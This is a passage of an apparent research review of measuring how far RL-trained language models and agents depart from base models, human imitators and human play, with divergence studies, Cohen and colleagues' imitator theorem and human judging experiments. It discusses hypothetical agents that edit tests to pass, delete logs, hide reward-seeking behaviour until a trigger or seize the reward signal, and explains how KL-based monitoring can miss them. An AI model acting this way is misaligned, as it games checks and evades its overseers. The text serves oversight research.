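
| Next word | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| So | 60% | 20% |
| But | 30% | 20% |
| Wait | 10% | 60% |

The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is 1.12 bits, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.23 bits. Training has made the model much more likely to stop and check its work at this point.

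The base model predicts each token given the trained model's earlier tokens. If a trajectory began in an unusual way, the divergence at later positions therefore measures how differently the base model would continue it, not whether the base model would have begun that way.

### Most positions hardly change

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, applies this measurement to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer to determine the reward. The main tests compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model, with two models trained from it with reinforcement learning. One was trained with DAPO, a method that has no penalty for moving away from the base model and allows fairly large changes in each update. The other was trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe.

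The models answered problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, 32 times each. The team ran the base model over the trained models' answers and computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' next-token distributions at every token. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of tokens for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. Yet on the 2024 problems the base model was right 8% of the time, the SimpleRL model 26% and the DAPO model 45%.

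The calculation could have exaggerated this result because it included only the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, which is how the models had generated their answers. For example, if the base model gives a token 75% and the trained model gives it 99%, each truncated list contains only that token and the divergence is zero. However, the team found a similar pattern when it repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions. The pattern also appeared in other models, including one from Mistral, and on graduate-level science questions.

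Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. When the Qwen team fine-tuned the same base model this way on 42,000 examples, high divergence appeared at many more positions throughout the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more directly by training copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on the same set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers, and others to reproduce solutions generated by a larger language model.

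| Measure | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model, mathematics problems | 0.084 | 0.372 |
| KL divergence from the base model, instruction-following test | 0.019 | 0.283 |
| Average change in a token's rank | 0.98 | 10.6 |

The last row compares a token's rank in the trained model with its rank in the base model. In one word puzzle, 15 tokens changed rank after reinforcement learning and 390 after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's answer was probably longer, which would explain some of the difference.

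The model here imitated another language model, so this result doesn't show that imitation generally takes a model further from people than reinforcement learning does. But training on examples of real human work would probably raise the divergence too. A model trained on recordings of programmers at work could behave more like a programmer and still get a higher departure score, because its base model learned mostly from what programmers publish.

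### Swapping tokens between the models

The Qwen team also tested whether the few positions that changed caused the gain in accuracy. In one experiment, the base model generated an answer, and the trained model supplied the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the reverse experiment, the trained model generated the answer and the base model supplied the tokens at those positions. The table gives the results for the 2024 problems and doesn't count swaps where both models chose the same token.

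| Model generating the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Changing a small share of the tokens was enough to recover or erase the gain. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive.

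The reverse experiment is weaker evidence, because switching models partway through an answer may itself lower accuracy. On the 2025 problems, about 31 base-model tokens per answer cut the SimpleRL model's accuracy from 12.7% to below 4%, which is worse than the base model's 5.3% on its own. Harm from switching cannot explain the recovery, in which the base model's accuracy tripled.

The number of tokens that need swapping depends on the rule for choosing positions. The Qwen team's threshold varied between experiments. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several rules, including one that swaps tokens where the base model's entropy is high and another that swaps tokens training has made much less probable. A simpler rule in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differ. Under that rule,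 the trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

Most of the tokens the base model substituted were plausible, and the Qwen team notes that even tokens a human reader would treat as interchangeable could send the answer in different directions. The positions with high divergence therefore affect whether the model succeeds, but a person comparing the two versions at such a position would often see no difference in approach.

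### Openings and unlikely tokens

The Qwen team found that divergence was highest, on average, near the start of an answer and rose slightly again near the end, where the model formats its result. In individual answers, large divergences also occurred at scattered points in between.

Wang and colleagues compared Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B with versions trained by reinforcement learning and found a much sharper concentration, with KL divergence peaking within the first two tokens and staying small afterwards. In Olmo, reinforcement learning raised the probability of opening with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. When the researchers gave the base model this opening and let it generate the rest, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning.

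The two studies' results may differ because of the models they used. Olmo's training data had already linked "Okay" with long worked solutions, so reinforcement learning only had to make that opening more common. Wang and colleagues expect the effect to be especially strong in models trained on such data, and they found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. They also studied reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, whereas a commercial system trained in several stages may change in more places.

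Part of the change in openings may serve no purpose. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes the most probable first token even more dominant, although the choice of first token has little to do with whether the answer is right. That finding comes from a model already trained to follow instructions. In base models, accuracy fell as the first token became less probable, which fits what Wang and colleagues found.

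Reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions with high divergence, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), the figure was between 89.3% and 99.4% at the most divergent tenth of positions. The opening was again the exception. With one type of reward, the trained model's top first token on AIME problems had a median rank of 14.5 or 18 in the base model's ranking, depending on the starting model.

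This restraint depends on the training method. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that rewards less predictable choices. It compares the model's probability for each token with the same model's probability when the prompt includes a correct solution. In correct answers, it gives extra credit to tokens that the solution made less likely.

Kim and colleagues tested the models on 30 problems that the base model usually got wrong. At high-divergence positions, ordinary reinforcement learning kept about 80% of the base model's top 20 candidate tokens, while the new method kept about half. The new method also raised tokens to first place from a base probability below 1 in 1,000 more than ten times as often as ordinary reinforcement learning did. This made the model more accurate. Starting from Qwen3-8B's base model, the new method scored 27.9% on the 2024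 AIME problems, against 19.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers therefore have a reason to adopt methods that move models further from their base.

Even these changes need not look strange to a person, because the words the new method tends to favour include "wait", "another" and "consider", which people use all the time.

### Mean and total divergence

Probabilities multiply along a trajectory, so their logarithms add up. The KL divergence between two models over whole trajectories is therefore

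KL(P‖Q) = average over the trained model's trajectories of Σₜ KL(Pₜ‖Qₜ),

where Pₜ and Qₜ are the trained and base models' probabilities at position t. Jensen-Shannon divergence does not add up this way. It cannot exceed 1 bit even for whole trajectories, so a sum of its values at each token is not the divergence between the trajectories.

Suppose 2% of the 1,000 tokens in a trajectory each have a KL divergence of 3 bits and the rest have none. The table compares this case with two others.

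| Trajectory | Mean per token (bits) | Total (bits) | Largest at one token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, 20 of them at 3 bits | 0.06 | 60 | 3 |
| 1,000 tokens, all at 0.06 bits | 0.06 | 60 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 tokens, 20 of them at 3 bits | 0.006 | 60 | 3 |

A total of 60 bits means that the trained model typically gives its own trajectory about 2⁶⁰ (roughly a billion billion) times the probability that the base model gives it, even though a mean of 0.06 bits per token makes the two models look almost the same. The third trajectory contains the same 20 unusual choices in ten times as much text, so its mean is ten times smaller. Measured by the mean, an agent that generates a lot of routine text would therefore appear closer to its base model than one that made the same choices in less text.

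Olmo's opening is a real example. The rise from 0.14 to 0.65 contributes at least about 1 bit of KL divergence. The base model's answers averaged about 4,800 tokens, and over that length 1 bit adds only 0.0002 bits to the mean per token. Yet supplying that opening accounts for the whole gain in accuracy.

The total divergence is hard to interpret because it grows with the length of the task and has no human-to-human baseline. Everyone has habits of wording, so a model that copied one person's writing perfectly would also have a large total divergence from a base model that represents everyone. None of these studies measures how large, so nobody can say whether 60 bits is a lot. An evaluator should at least report the length, the total and the largest per-token values, and then read the text around the largest ones.

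### Rewording and changes of plan

Token-level divergence depends on the exact tokens, regardless of their meaning. In the 38 answers that *What RL Brings to Reasoning* analyses, the trained model replaced 9,472 of the base model's token choices, and 373 of these replacements differed only in how the models split the same text into tokens. A change of style has a similar but larger effect. If training leads a model to write "therefore" where people usually write "so", each instance adds to the score, although the reasoning is the same.

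A change of plan may add very little to the total divergence between the two models. Suppose an agent has to make a failing program pass its tests. The base model gives a probability of 0.999 to a first word that leads to repairing the program and 0.001 to one that leads to editing the tests, while the trained model always chooses to edit the tests. After that word, both models predict the rest of the trajectory equally well, so only the first word adds to the divergence. A second agent repairs the program as usual, but training has changed its wording, which could add more divergence if the changes affect many tokens.

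| Agent, over 5,000 tokens | Where it diverges | Mean per token (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the tests | 1 token at 10 bits | 0.002 | 10 |
| Repairs the program in different words | 500 tokens at 0.5 bits | 0.05 | 250 |

The harmless agent departs 25 times as far by either the mean or the total. The largest single-token divergence identifies the change of plan here, but only because the whole decision falls on one word. If the agent's plan emerged over many small choices, no token would stand out. Grouping tokens into actions that agents and people share would reduce the effect of wording, but it has its own difficulties.

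A token's divergence is also unrelated to its consequences. Wang and colleagues gave Olmo's base model harmful requests and supplied the first words of its answer. When the answer opened with "Okay" and a comma, 42.4% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.2% when a full stop and a blank line came before "Okay". A reader would hardly notice the difference between these openings, and a small divergence is compatible with even larger differences in behaviour.

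### Access to the models

All of these studies use models whose parameters are public, because the measurement needs both models' probabilities at every token. For the leading closed systems, generally only the developers can make the comparison, because they don't release the base models and reveal few token probabilities, if any.

An outsider could still run a public base model over a closed system's text and compute the base model's excess surprise, since that measure needs only the actions taken. But the result would combine the effects of reinforcement learning with every other difference between the two companies' models, including their training data. It would also miss any hidden reasoning, where a change of plan may first appear.

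## Why closeness to an imitator does not guarantee closeness to people

Even an evaluator with full access to the agent and the imitator (the imitation policy or base model that stands in for people) can only measure the distance between the two. In Diplomacy and driving, the imitators were worse than the people they copied, and the agents improved on the imitators. Imitators can also give some probability to things that people never do, and an agent that does those things can stay close to the imitator while moving far from people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that a capable agent could exploit this error, and they trained a language model to test part of the argument.

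### Small divergences that hide a large one

Suppose the programmers at one company never delete the logs of their own work. An imitator trained on their records gives this action a probability of 1 in 1,000, because the records contain too few similar situations to rule it out. At a second company, programmers delete the logs once in a million decisions. The table gives the KL divergence of three agents from the imitator and from each group of programmers for a single decision.

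| How often the agent deletes the logs | From the imitator (bits) | From people who never do it | From people who do it once in a million (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | infinite | 0.009 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.21 | infinite | 0.71 |
| Always | 9.97 | infinite | 19.93 |

The first agent copies the imitator exactly, so its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the people at the first company is infinite. Proposition 1 in the paper by Cohen and colleagues generalizes this example by showing that the agent's divergence from the people can be infinite however close both are to the imitator. The value is infinite only if people never do the thing, which no finite set of records can establish. But the last column shows that the problem remains when people do it very rarely.

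Better training does not necessarily remove the error. Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, only 0.0014 bits in the example, but KL in that direction increases very little when the imitator adds strategies that people don't use.

An imitator needs a lot of data to rule out an action. A standard estimate of the probability of an event that has not happened in n trials is 1/(n + 2), so the imitator needs about 1,000 similar decisions to put the probability of an action nobody took at 1 in 1,000, and about a million to put it at 1 in a million. It has no similar decisions to use when a situation is unlike any in the records.

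### How an agent could use the imitator's uncertainty

An agent trained for reward can turn a small probability into a large one, even under a KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the best policy under this penalty, given by the earlier formula, as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.1, one action earns a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. If the imitator gives the rewarded action a probability of 1 in 10,000, the best policy takes it 69% of the time. The best policy would never take that action if the imitator gave it zero probability.

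The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how people behave, giving more weight to those that predicted the records well. One hypothesis might be that people will keep acting as they do in the records. Another might be that they will do so until a message of only zeros first arrives, and will then do whatever earns the most reward. If no such message has ever arrived, both hypotheses fit the records equally well. The second is less plausible only because it is a little more complicated, so the imitator must still give it some probability. An agent can therefore behave normally until the message arrives, then pursue reward by any means, and still diverge only modestly from the imitator.

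The formal version uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method in which every possible prediction program is a hypothesis. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. The proof has four steps.

1. Take any program in the mixture and add an instruction: once event E has happened, search for a policy with expected reward above v and follow it. This makes the program Δ bits longer.
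2. The longer program's weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Until E happens the two make identical predictions, so no data can change this ratio.
3. Doing this for every program shows that at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight predicts the reward-seeking policy after E.
4. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. Taking logarithms, the policy's total divergence from the imitator, from E onwards, is less than Δ bits.

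The extra length Δ is the sum of four parts.

| What the added code has to specify | Length |
|---|---|
| The search procedure | A constant, which Cohen and colleagues describe as small |
| The reward to maximise | Very short if the agent simply adds up its rewards |
| The event E | Short if E is simple |
| The target v multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far | Hard to interpret, but rounding v can shorten it at some cost in reward |

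Suppose Δ is 100 bits. The probability of getting the reward-seeking policy by sampling from the imitator could then be as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically never. But an agent that adopts this policy and takes a million more actions diverges from the imitator by at most 0.0001 bits per action on average. Until E happens, the agent can copy the imitator exactly and use none of its permitted divergence.

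The theorem proves that such a policy exists but does not show that training would find it. The agent would have to be capable enough to recognise the event and work out the plan. The result is harmful only if obtaining near-maximal reward is harmful, for instance because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. Flawed rewards are a realistic worry. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025) summarises a mathematical analysis in which a learned reward with low average error can still lead to a bad policy, even when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

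### Why more human data helps so slowly

More records make the imitator better at predicting people in familiar situations, but in the theorem they matter mainly because they leave fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Once an event has appeared in the records, the imitator has data on what people do after it, so the agent has to wait for a different event. The largest safe allowance grows only as fast as the length of the description of the simplest event that has not yet happened.

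Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "action number T takes place", which can be far in the future and still take only a few words to describe. After a million actions, for example, action number one billion is still to come, and after a billion, action number one trillion is.

This proof is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because an agent that runs for a million actions never reaches its trillionth. The practical risk depends on how often simple, unprecedented events occur while the agent is running. Cohen and colleagues note that self-driving cars still meet road conditions that enormous datasets don't contain. This is good evidence that new situations are common, but not that they are simple in the theorem's sense.

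Replacing KL divergence with another distance would make the problem worse. A limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities, lets an agent move a fixed amount of probability to any action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise reward, even if the imitator copies people perfectly. Jensen-Shannon divergence is also bounded and has a similar weakness as a measure. If 1% of an agent's actions are ones people never take, and it otherwise behaves as they do, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.005 bits.

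### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested the argument with the base model of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model from Mistral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The base model wrote the student's replies and also served as the imitator. A separate sentiment classifier scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

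A fixed penalty per token, the usual practice, did not work. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore gave the agent a divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats (14.4 or 28.9 bits) for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget in the first few turns to establish this pattern, and the student began to give empty replies too. The classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, so each one earned 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more turns into the conversation. After several empty turns, the base model predicts more of them, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent could not make the replies reliably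 empty, but it used nearly all its budget moving in that direction.

GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had a smaller budget for departing from the base model.

| Comparison | Teacher with the smaller budget judged better | Teacher with the smaller budget judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
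| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers also retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Because the average fell while the behaviour stayed as strange or became stranger, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total divergence instead.

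To judge how far the silent teacher was from people, Cohen and colleagues reason that an agent diverges from the imitator by 10 nats if it always does something the imitator would do in about 1 conversation in 22,000. They doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing in that many of the training conversations, especially after a student writes something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent diverges from the source of the training data by more than 10 nats. This is plausible but remains a guess, since they did not examine the training data, and text from the internet probably includes broken transcripts with missing lines.

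The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent did amplify silence, a simple behaviour that the imitator fails to rule out. But the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximises reward, and silence is simple for other reasons. The peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2025), still states that current systems "are too weak to exhibit this theorized failure precisely".

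A commenter on LessWrong's page for *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compares the result to adversarial images, which fool a classifier although they differ only slightly from ordinary pictures. The commenter suggests checking divergence at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text, but did not test this. In another discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter argues that a KL penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to constrain long-term plans. That is also an intuition, but it agrees with the earlier calculation, in which switching to editing the tests added 10 bits to the divergence and harmless rewording added 250.

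### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps only the hypotheses that remain plausible given the records and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

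| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Ordinary imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the program | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Ask a colleague | 30% | 49% | 39.5% | 30% |
| Delete the logs | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

If the true description of people is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. An agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from people, so an evaluator could trust a low score. The method can also produce false alarms. If hypothesis 2 is right, people sometimes delete the logs, but the imitator gives that action zero probability.

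The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. Several imitators trained separately might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the imitators may all miss the same possibility. Someone also has to answer the requests for help. An earlier theorem guarantees that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rare but need not stop. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, this condition would hold and the agent would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

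Restricting an agent to human-like behaviour could also limit what it can achieve, as Cohen and colleagues accept. Another commenter on the *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* page objects that people may want an AI to reach ordinary goals, such as curing malaria, through steps no person would take.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) later extended the pessimistic approach to judging whether an action is harmful in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They search for hypotheses that are cautious but still plausible, and leave open how to turn their theory into a practical safeguard.

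### Quantilization

Quantilization is a related proposal from Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that an agent that maximises a goal can do damage the goal doesn't mention, such as crashing the stock market to make money on it. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in some trusted distribution, such as the things people do, by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q of that distribution.

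A quantilizer with q at 1% can make no action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If people cause some disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. Its KL divergence from the distribution is also at most log₂(100), or 6.64 bits. But an agent limited only to 6.64 bits of KL divergence could raise the probability of the same disaster to about 38%, because KL divergence is an average over actions. An evaluator could therefore report the largest ratio between the agent's and the reference's probabilities for any action, as well as the divergence.

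In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a bound on how much a quantilizer can lose when its reward signal is sometimes false. Their agent tries every state, then stays in one chosen at random from those with high observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states report a false reward, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound assumes that good states are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state. Choosing at random among whole policies would be less safe, because many policies might collect their reward from the same false source. They define a version that avoids this problem but call it unsuitable for practical use.

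These guarantees hold only relative to the starting distribution. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, such as a language model with the right prompt. The trusted distribution is then an imitator with the errors already described, and quantilization can multiply their probability by up to 1/q. At q = 1%, the imitator that gave log deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000 could yield a quantilizer that deletes the logs 10% of the time. A participant in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

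### Scores in situations the human data do not cover

A low score against an imitator is good evidence of human-like behaviour where many people have faced the same kind of decision, because the imitator's small probabilities then rest on many observations. This evidence is weakest in situations the human data don't cover. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions in a new situation, and the imitator gives each the same probability. Every action then has a surprise of 9.97 bits, which is also the surprise expected of a person's action, so the excess surprise is zero whatever the agent does. Even if every person would choose the same action, the agent could choose a different one and still score zero.

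Averaging over a trajectory hides these cases among routine steps. An evaluator can look for them by training several imitators on different samples of the human records and comparing their probabilities at each step. A low score is more believable where the imitators agree, though imitators with the same gap in their data can make the same mistake. Where they disagree, the evaluator can use the lowest probability any of them gives. This is a crude version of the pessimistic imitator and will sometimes make ordinary behaviour look strange. At the steps that matter most, the evaluator would need new human evidence, either from people doing the same task or from people who know the work and can judge what the agent did.

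## Expert and lay judgments of whether play looks human

People who know a game can judge an agent's play without an imitator. Researchers collect these judgments in three ways. In a Turing test, judges try to tell a person from a machine. In a ranking test, judges pick the more human-like of two performances in each comparison, and researchers rank the performers by how often judges picked them. In free commentary, experts describe in their own words what is unusual about a player's style.

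Alan Turing's first version of the Turing test was a game of chess. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, quote his plan from a 1948 report. A "rather poor" chess player exchanges moves with another room, where the opponent is either a second rather poor player or a "paper machine", a chess program that an operator works through by hand. Turing wrote that the first player may find it hard to tell which opponent he is playing, and reported having carried out a less idealised form of the experiment.

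Temtsin and Bartneck argue that the weakness of the human opponent matters because weaker players rely more on searching through possible moves, as a machine does, while stronger players rely more on recognising familiar positions. A judge might therefore confuse a weak player with a machine because the person is playing like one. Whether or not Turing intended this, the result of a Turing test depends on which people the machine has to resemble.

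### A Turing test for chess opponents

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, had 24 chess players each play eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents, and decide after each game whether the opponent was a person or an engine. The opponents were a person rated 1136 on the Lichess scale, the version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100, Stockfish weakened to skill level 4 out of 20, and Stockfish at full strength.

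Before playing, the judges said they would try to identify engines by their odd mistakes, needless sacrifices, very precise tactics, and quick replies in complicated positions where a person would need time. Eisma and colleagues removed the timing clue by having the experimenter make every move after about 10 seconds, whether a person or an engine had chosen it.

The judges usually recognised full-strength Stockfish as an engine and often took Maia for a person. They called the weakened Stockfish's moves strange relatively often, which agrees with McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's finding that weakening Stockfish does not make its mistakes human. The evidence here comes from people who faced the moves rather than from a count of how many moves matched human ones.

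Eisma and colleagues conclude that where machines are far stronger than people, a Turing test measures whether a machine can produce the inferior moves that people play. Full-strength Stockfish can fail by playing too well, so its failure is weak evidence that its strategies are strange.

Judging one opponent at a time can also introduce bias, because some judges are quicker than others to suspect a machine. Suppose judges call an engine human in 60% of its games. The engine has passed if they call real people human equally often, but it has clearly failed if they call real people human in 95% of games. Researchers can avoid this bias by showing judges a person and a machine side by side and asking which is the person.

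An experiment of this size can hardly settle whether stronger players are better judges, though one might expect them to be. The judges' skill varied widely, with an average rating of 1564 and a standard deviation of 430, but each opponent played only 48 games. Splitting the judges into a stronger and a weaker half would leave each half with 24 games against each opponent, and their success rates would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

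Judges can also interpret the same behaviour in opposite ways. Eisma and colleagues describe an experiment by Bazilinskyy and others in which people watched a self-driving car pass. When it braked hard, some observers thought a computer would never brake so aggressively, while others thought its sensors had detected too late that it needed to brake. In a study of chatbots by Warwick and Shah, some judges took humour as a sign of a computer trying to seem human.

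### Judging videos of a simulated hand

Two robotics studies make it possible to compare human judgments with distance scores for the same agents. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a simulated hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, twirls a pen or moves a ball. For each task they had 25 recordings of people controlling the hand remotely. Their method, Macro Action Quantization (MAQ), learns a small set of movements, each eight or nine steps long, from these recordings and restricts the agent to those movements. They tested three reinforcement-learning algorithms (IQL, SAC and RLPD) with and without MAQ, and an imitation policy for comparison.

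Guo and colleagues measured distance from people in two ways. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses two trajectories in time until they line up as well as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. Wasserstein distance ignores order and measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. They applied each measure to both the situations the agent passed through and its actions, giving four scores. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is the distance among three human recordings kept for testing and 0 is the distance of an agent that acts at random.

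Nineteen people then judged videos. In the Turing test, they saw one clip of a person and one of an agent and chose the one they thought was human. If an agent were indistinguishable from people, judges would choose it 50% of the time. In the ranking test, both clips could come from agents. The distance score in the table is the average of the four scores over all tasks.

| Performer | Distance score (higher is closer) | Chosen as human in the Turing test | Preferred in the ranking test | Success at the tasks |
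|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | – | 74% | 100% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 0.66 | 39% | 71% | 52% |
| SAC with MAQ | 0.66 | 34% | 61% | 28% |
| IQL with MAQ | 0.71 | 32% | 61% | 39% |
| Imitation policy | 0.36 | 24% | 43% | 11% |
| RLPD | 0.19 | 24% | 38% | 68% |
| SAC | −0.24 | 19% | 14% | 19% |
| IQL | 0.40 | 13% | 38% | 14% |

The distance score for people comes from applying the same formula to the human recordings that Guo and colleagues used for training. It is below 1, probably because the baseline includes each test recording's distance from itself, which is zero.

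Every agent with MAQ was more human-like than every agent without it, according to both the judges' choices and the distance scores, but the two measures ranked the agents differently within each group. In both groups, IQL had the best distance score but fooled the fewest judges. IQL with MAQ was about as close to the test recordings as other people were, yet judges correctly picked the real person over it in 68% of trials.

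Each Turing-test percentage comes from 76 trials, which leaves a margin of error of up to 11 points. The differences between the three agents with MAQ could therefore be due to chance. The gap between 32% and the 50% expected of a perfect imitation is too large to be due to chance.

The judges' comments can describe what was strange about an agent's method, which the distance scores can't. Without MAQ, the RLPD agent opened the door in 96% of attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling. One judge wrote, "Its wrist performed a weird gesture and opened the door rudely." The distance scores also put this agent far from people on the door task.

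Judges sometimes found an agent human-like even when it failed the task. On the hammer task, four of them ranked IQL with MAQ as the most human-like performer, although it never drove in the nail within the simulation's limit of 200 steps. People took 451 steps on average, so an agent that moves at a human pace will often run out of time. When Guo and colleagues extended the limit to 450 steps, the success rate of RLPD with MAQ rose from 56% to 72%.

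### Selected clips and shifting rankings

*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) refined macro action quantization (MAQ) by learning movements at two levels of detail. Luqman and colleagues tested the new method, HiMAQ, on the same four tasks with 22 judges. In the Turing test, judges chose the best agent, RLPD with HiMAQ, as the human in 43% of trials, against 37% for RLPD with MAQ. If the 528 trials were spread evenly over the ten agents, each agent had about 53, for a margin of error of about 13 points. The improvement could easily be chance, and Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that they need more judges and formal significance tests.

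IQL again had the better distance score (0.73 with HiMAQ, against 0.71 for RLPD), but the judges again preferred RLPD (43% against 38%). They described the IQL agents as touching objects with a precision and force that felt mechanical, and the RLPD agents as approaching objects more gradually. The gaps are small, but the same disagreement in two studies suggests that judges notice something about how the hand makes contact that the distance scores mostly don't capture.

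The 43% comes from the agent's best trajectories. For each agent and task, Luqman and colleagues ranked 25 trajectories by a combination of success and human-likeness, then drew the clips from the top five. The comparison between agents is fair because all were treated the same way, but the typical trajectory was probably easier to recognise as a machine's. An evaluator looking for departures from human practice should instead show judges the trajectories that look least human.

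Ranking results also depend on which performers take part. Judges preferred RLPD with MAQ in 71% of comparisons in the 2025 study but 48% in the 2026 study. The 2025 comparisons included the weak agents without MAQ, while the 2026 ranking included only people and agents with MAQ or HiMAQ. Percentages from different ranking tests therefore can't be compared.

Judges preferred the human clip to the agent's in 74% of comparisons in 2025 and 71% in 2026. One judge in the 2026 study rejected a human recording because the hand overshot its target and needed two corrections, a movement Luqman and colleagues attribute to the remote control. The judge was comparing the clip with an idea of how people move, while the distance scores compare an agent with recordings of people using an awkward device. An agent can therefore be close to one of these references and far from the other.

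### What grandmasters said about AlphaZero

The best-known expert commentary on an AI's style concerns AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without human games. The first reactions were mostly about its strength. In *AlphaZero Chess*, Chess.com's report on leading grandmasters' opinions of AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, Fabiano Caruana said he was amazed and didn't think any other engine had shown such dominance.

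*AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the full results (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), quotes several more detailed remarks from players who had studied the games.

| Commentator | Remark | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov, former world chess champion | It plays in a very dynamic style, much like his own | Himself |
| Matthew Sadler, chess grandmaster | Its pieces swarm around the opponent's king, and it has a "very human sense of consistent purpose" | Traditional engines |
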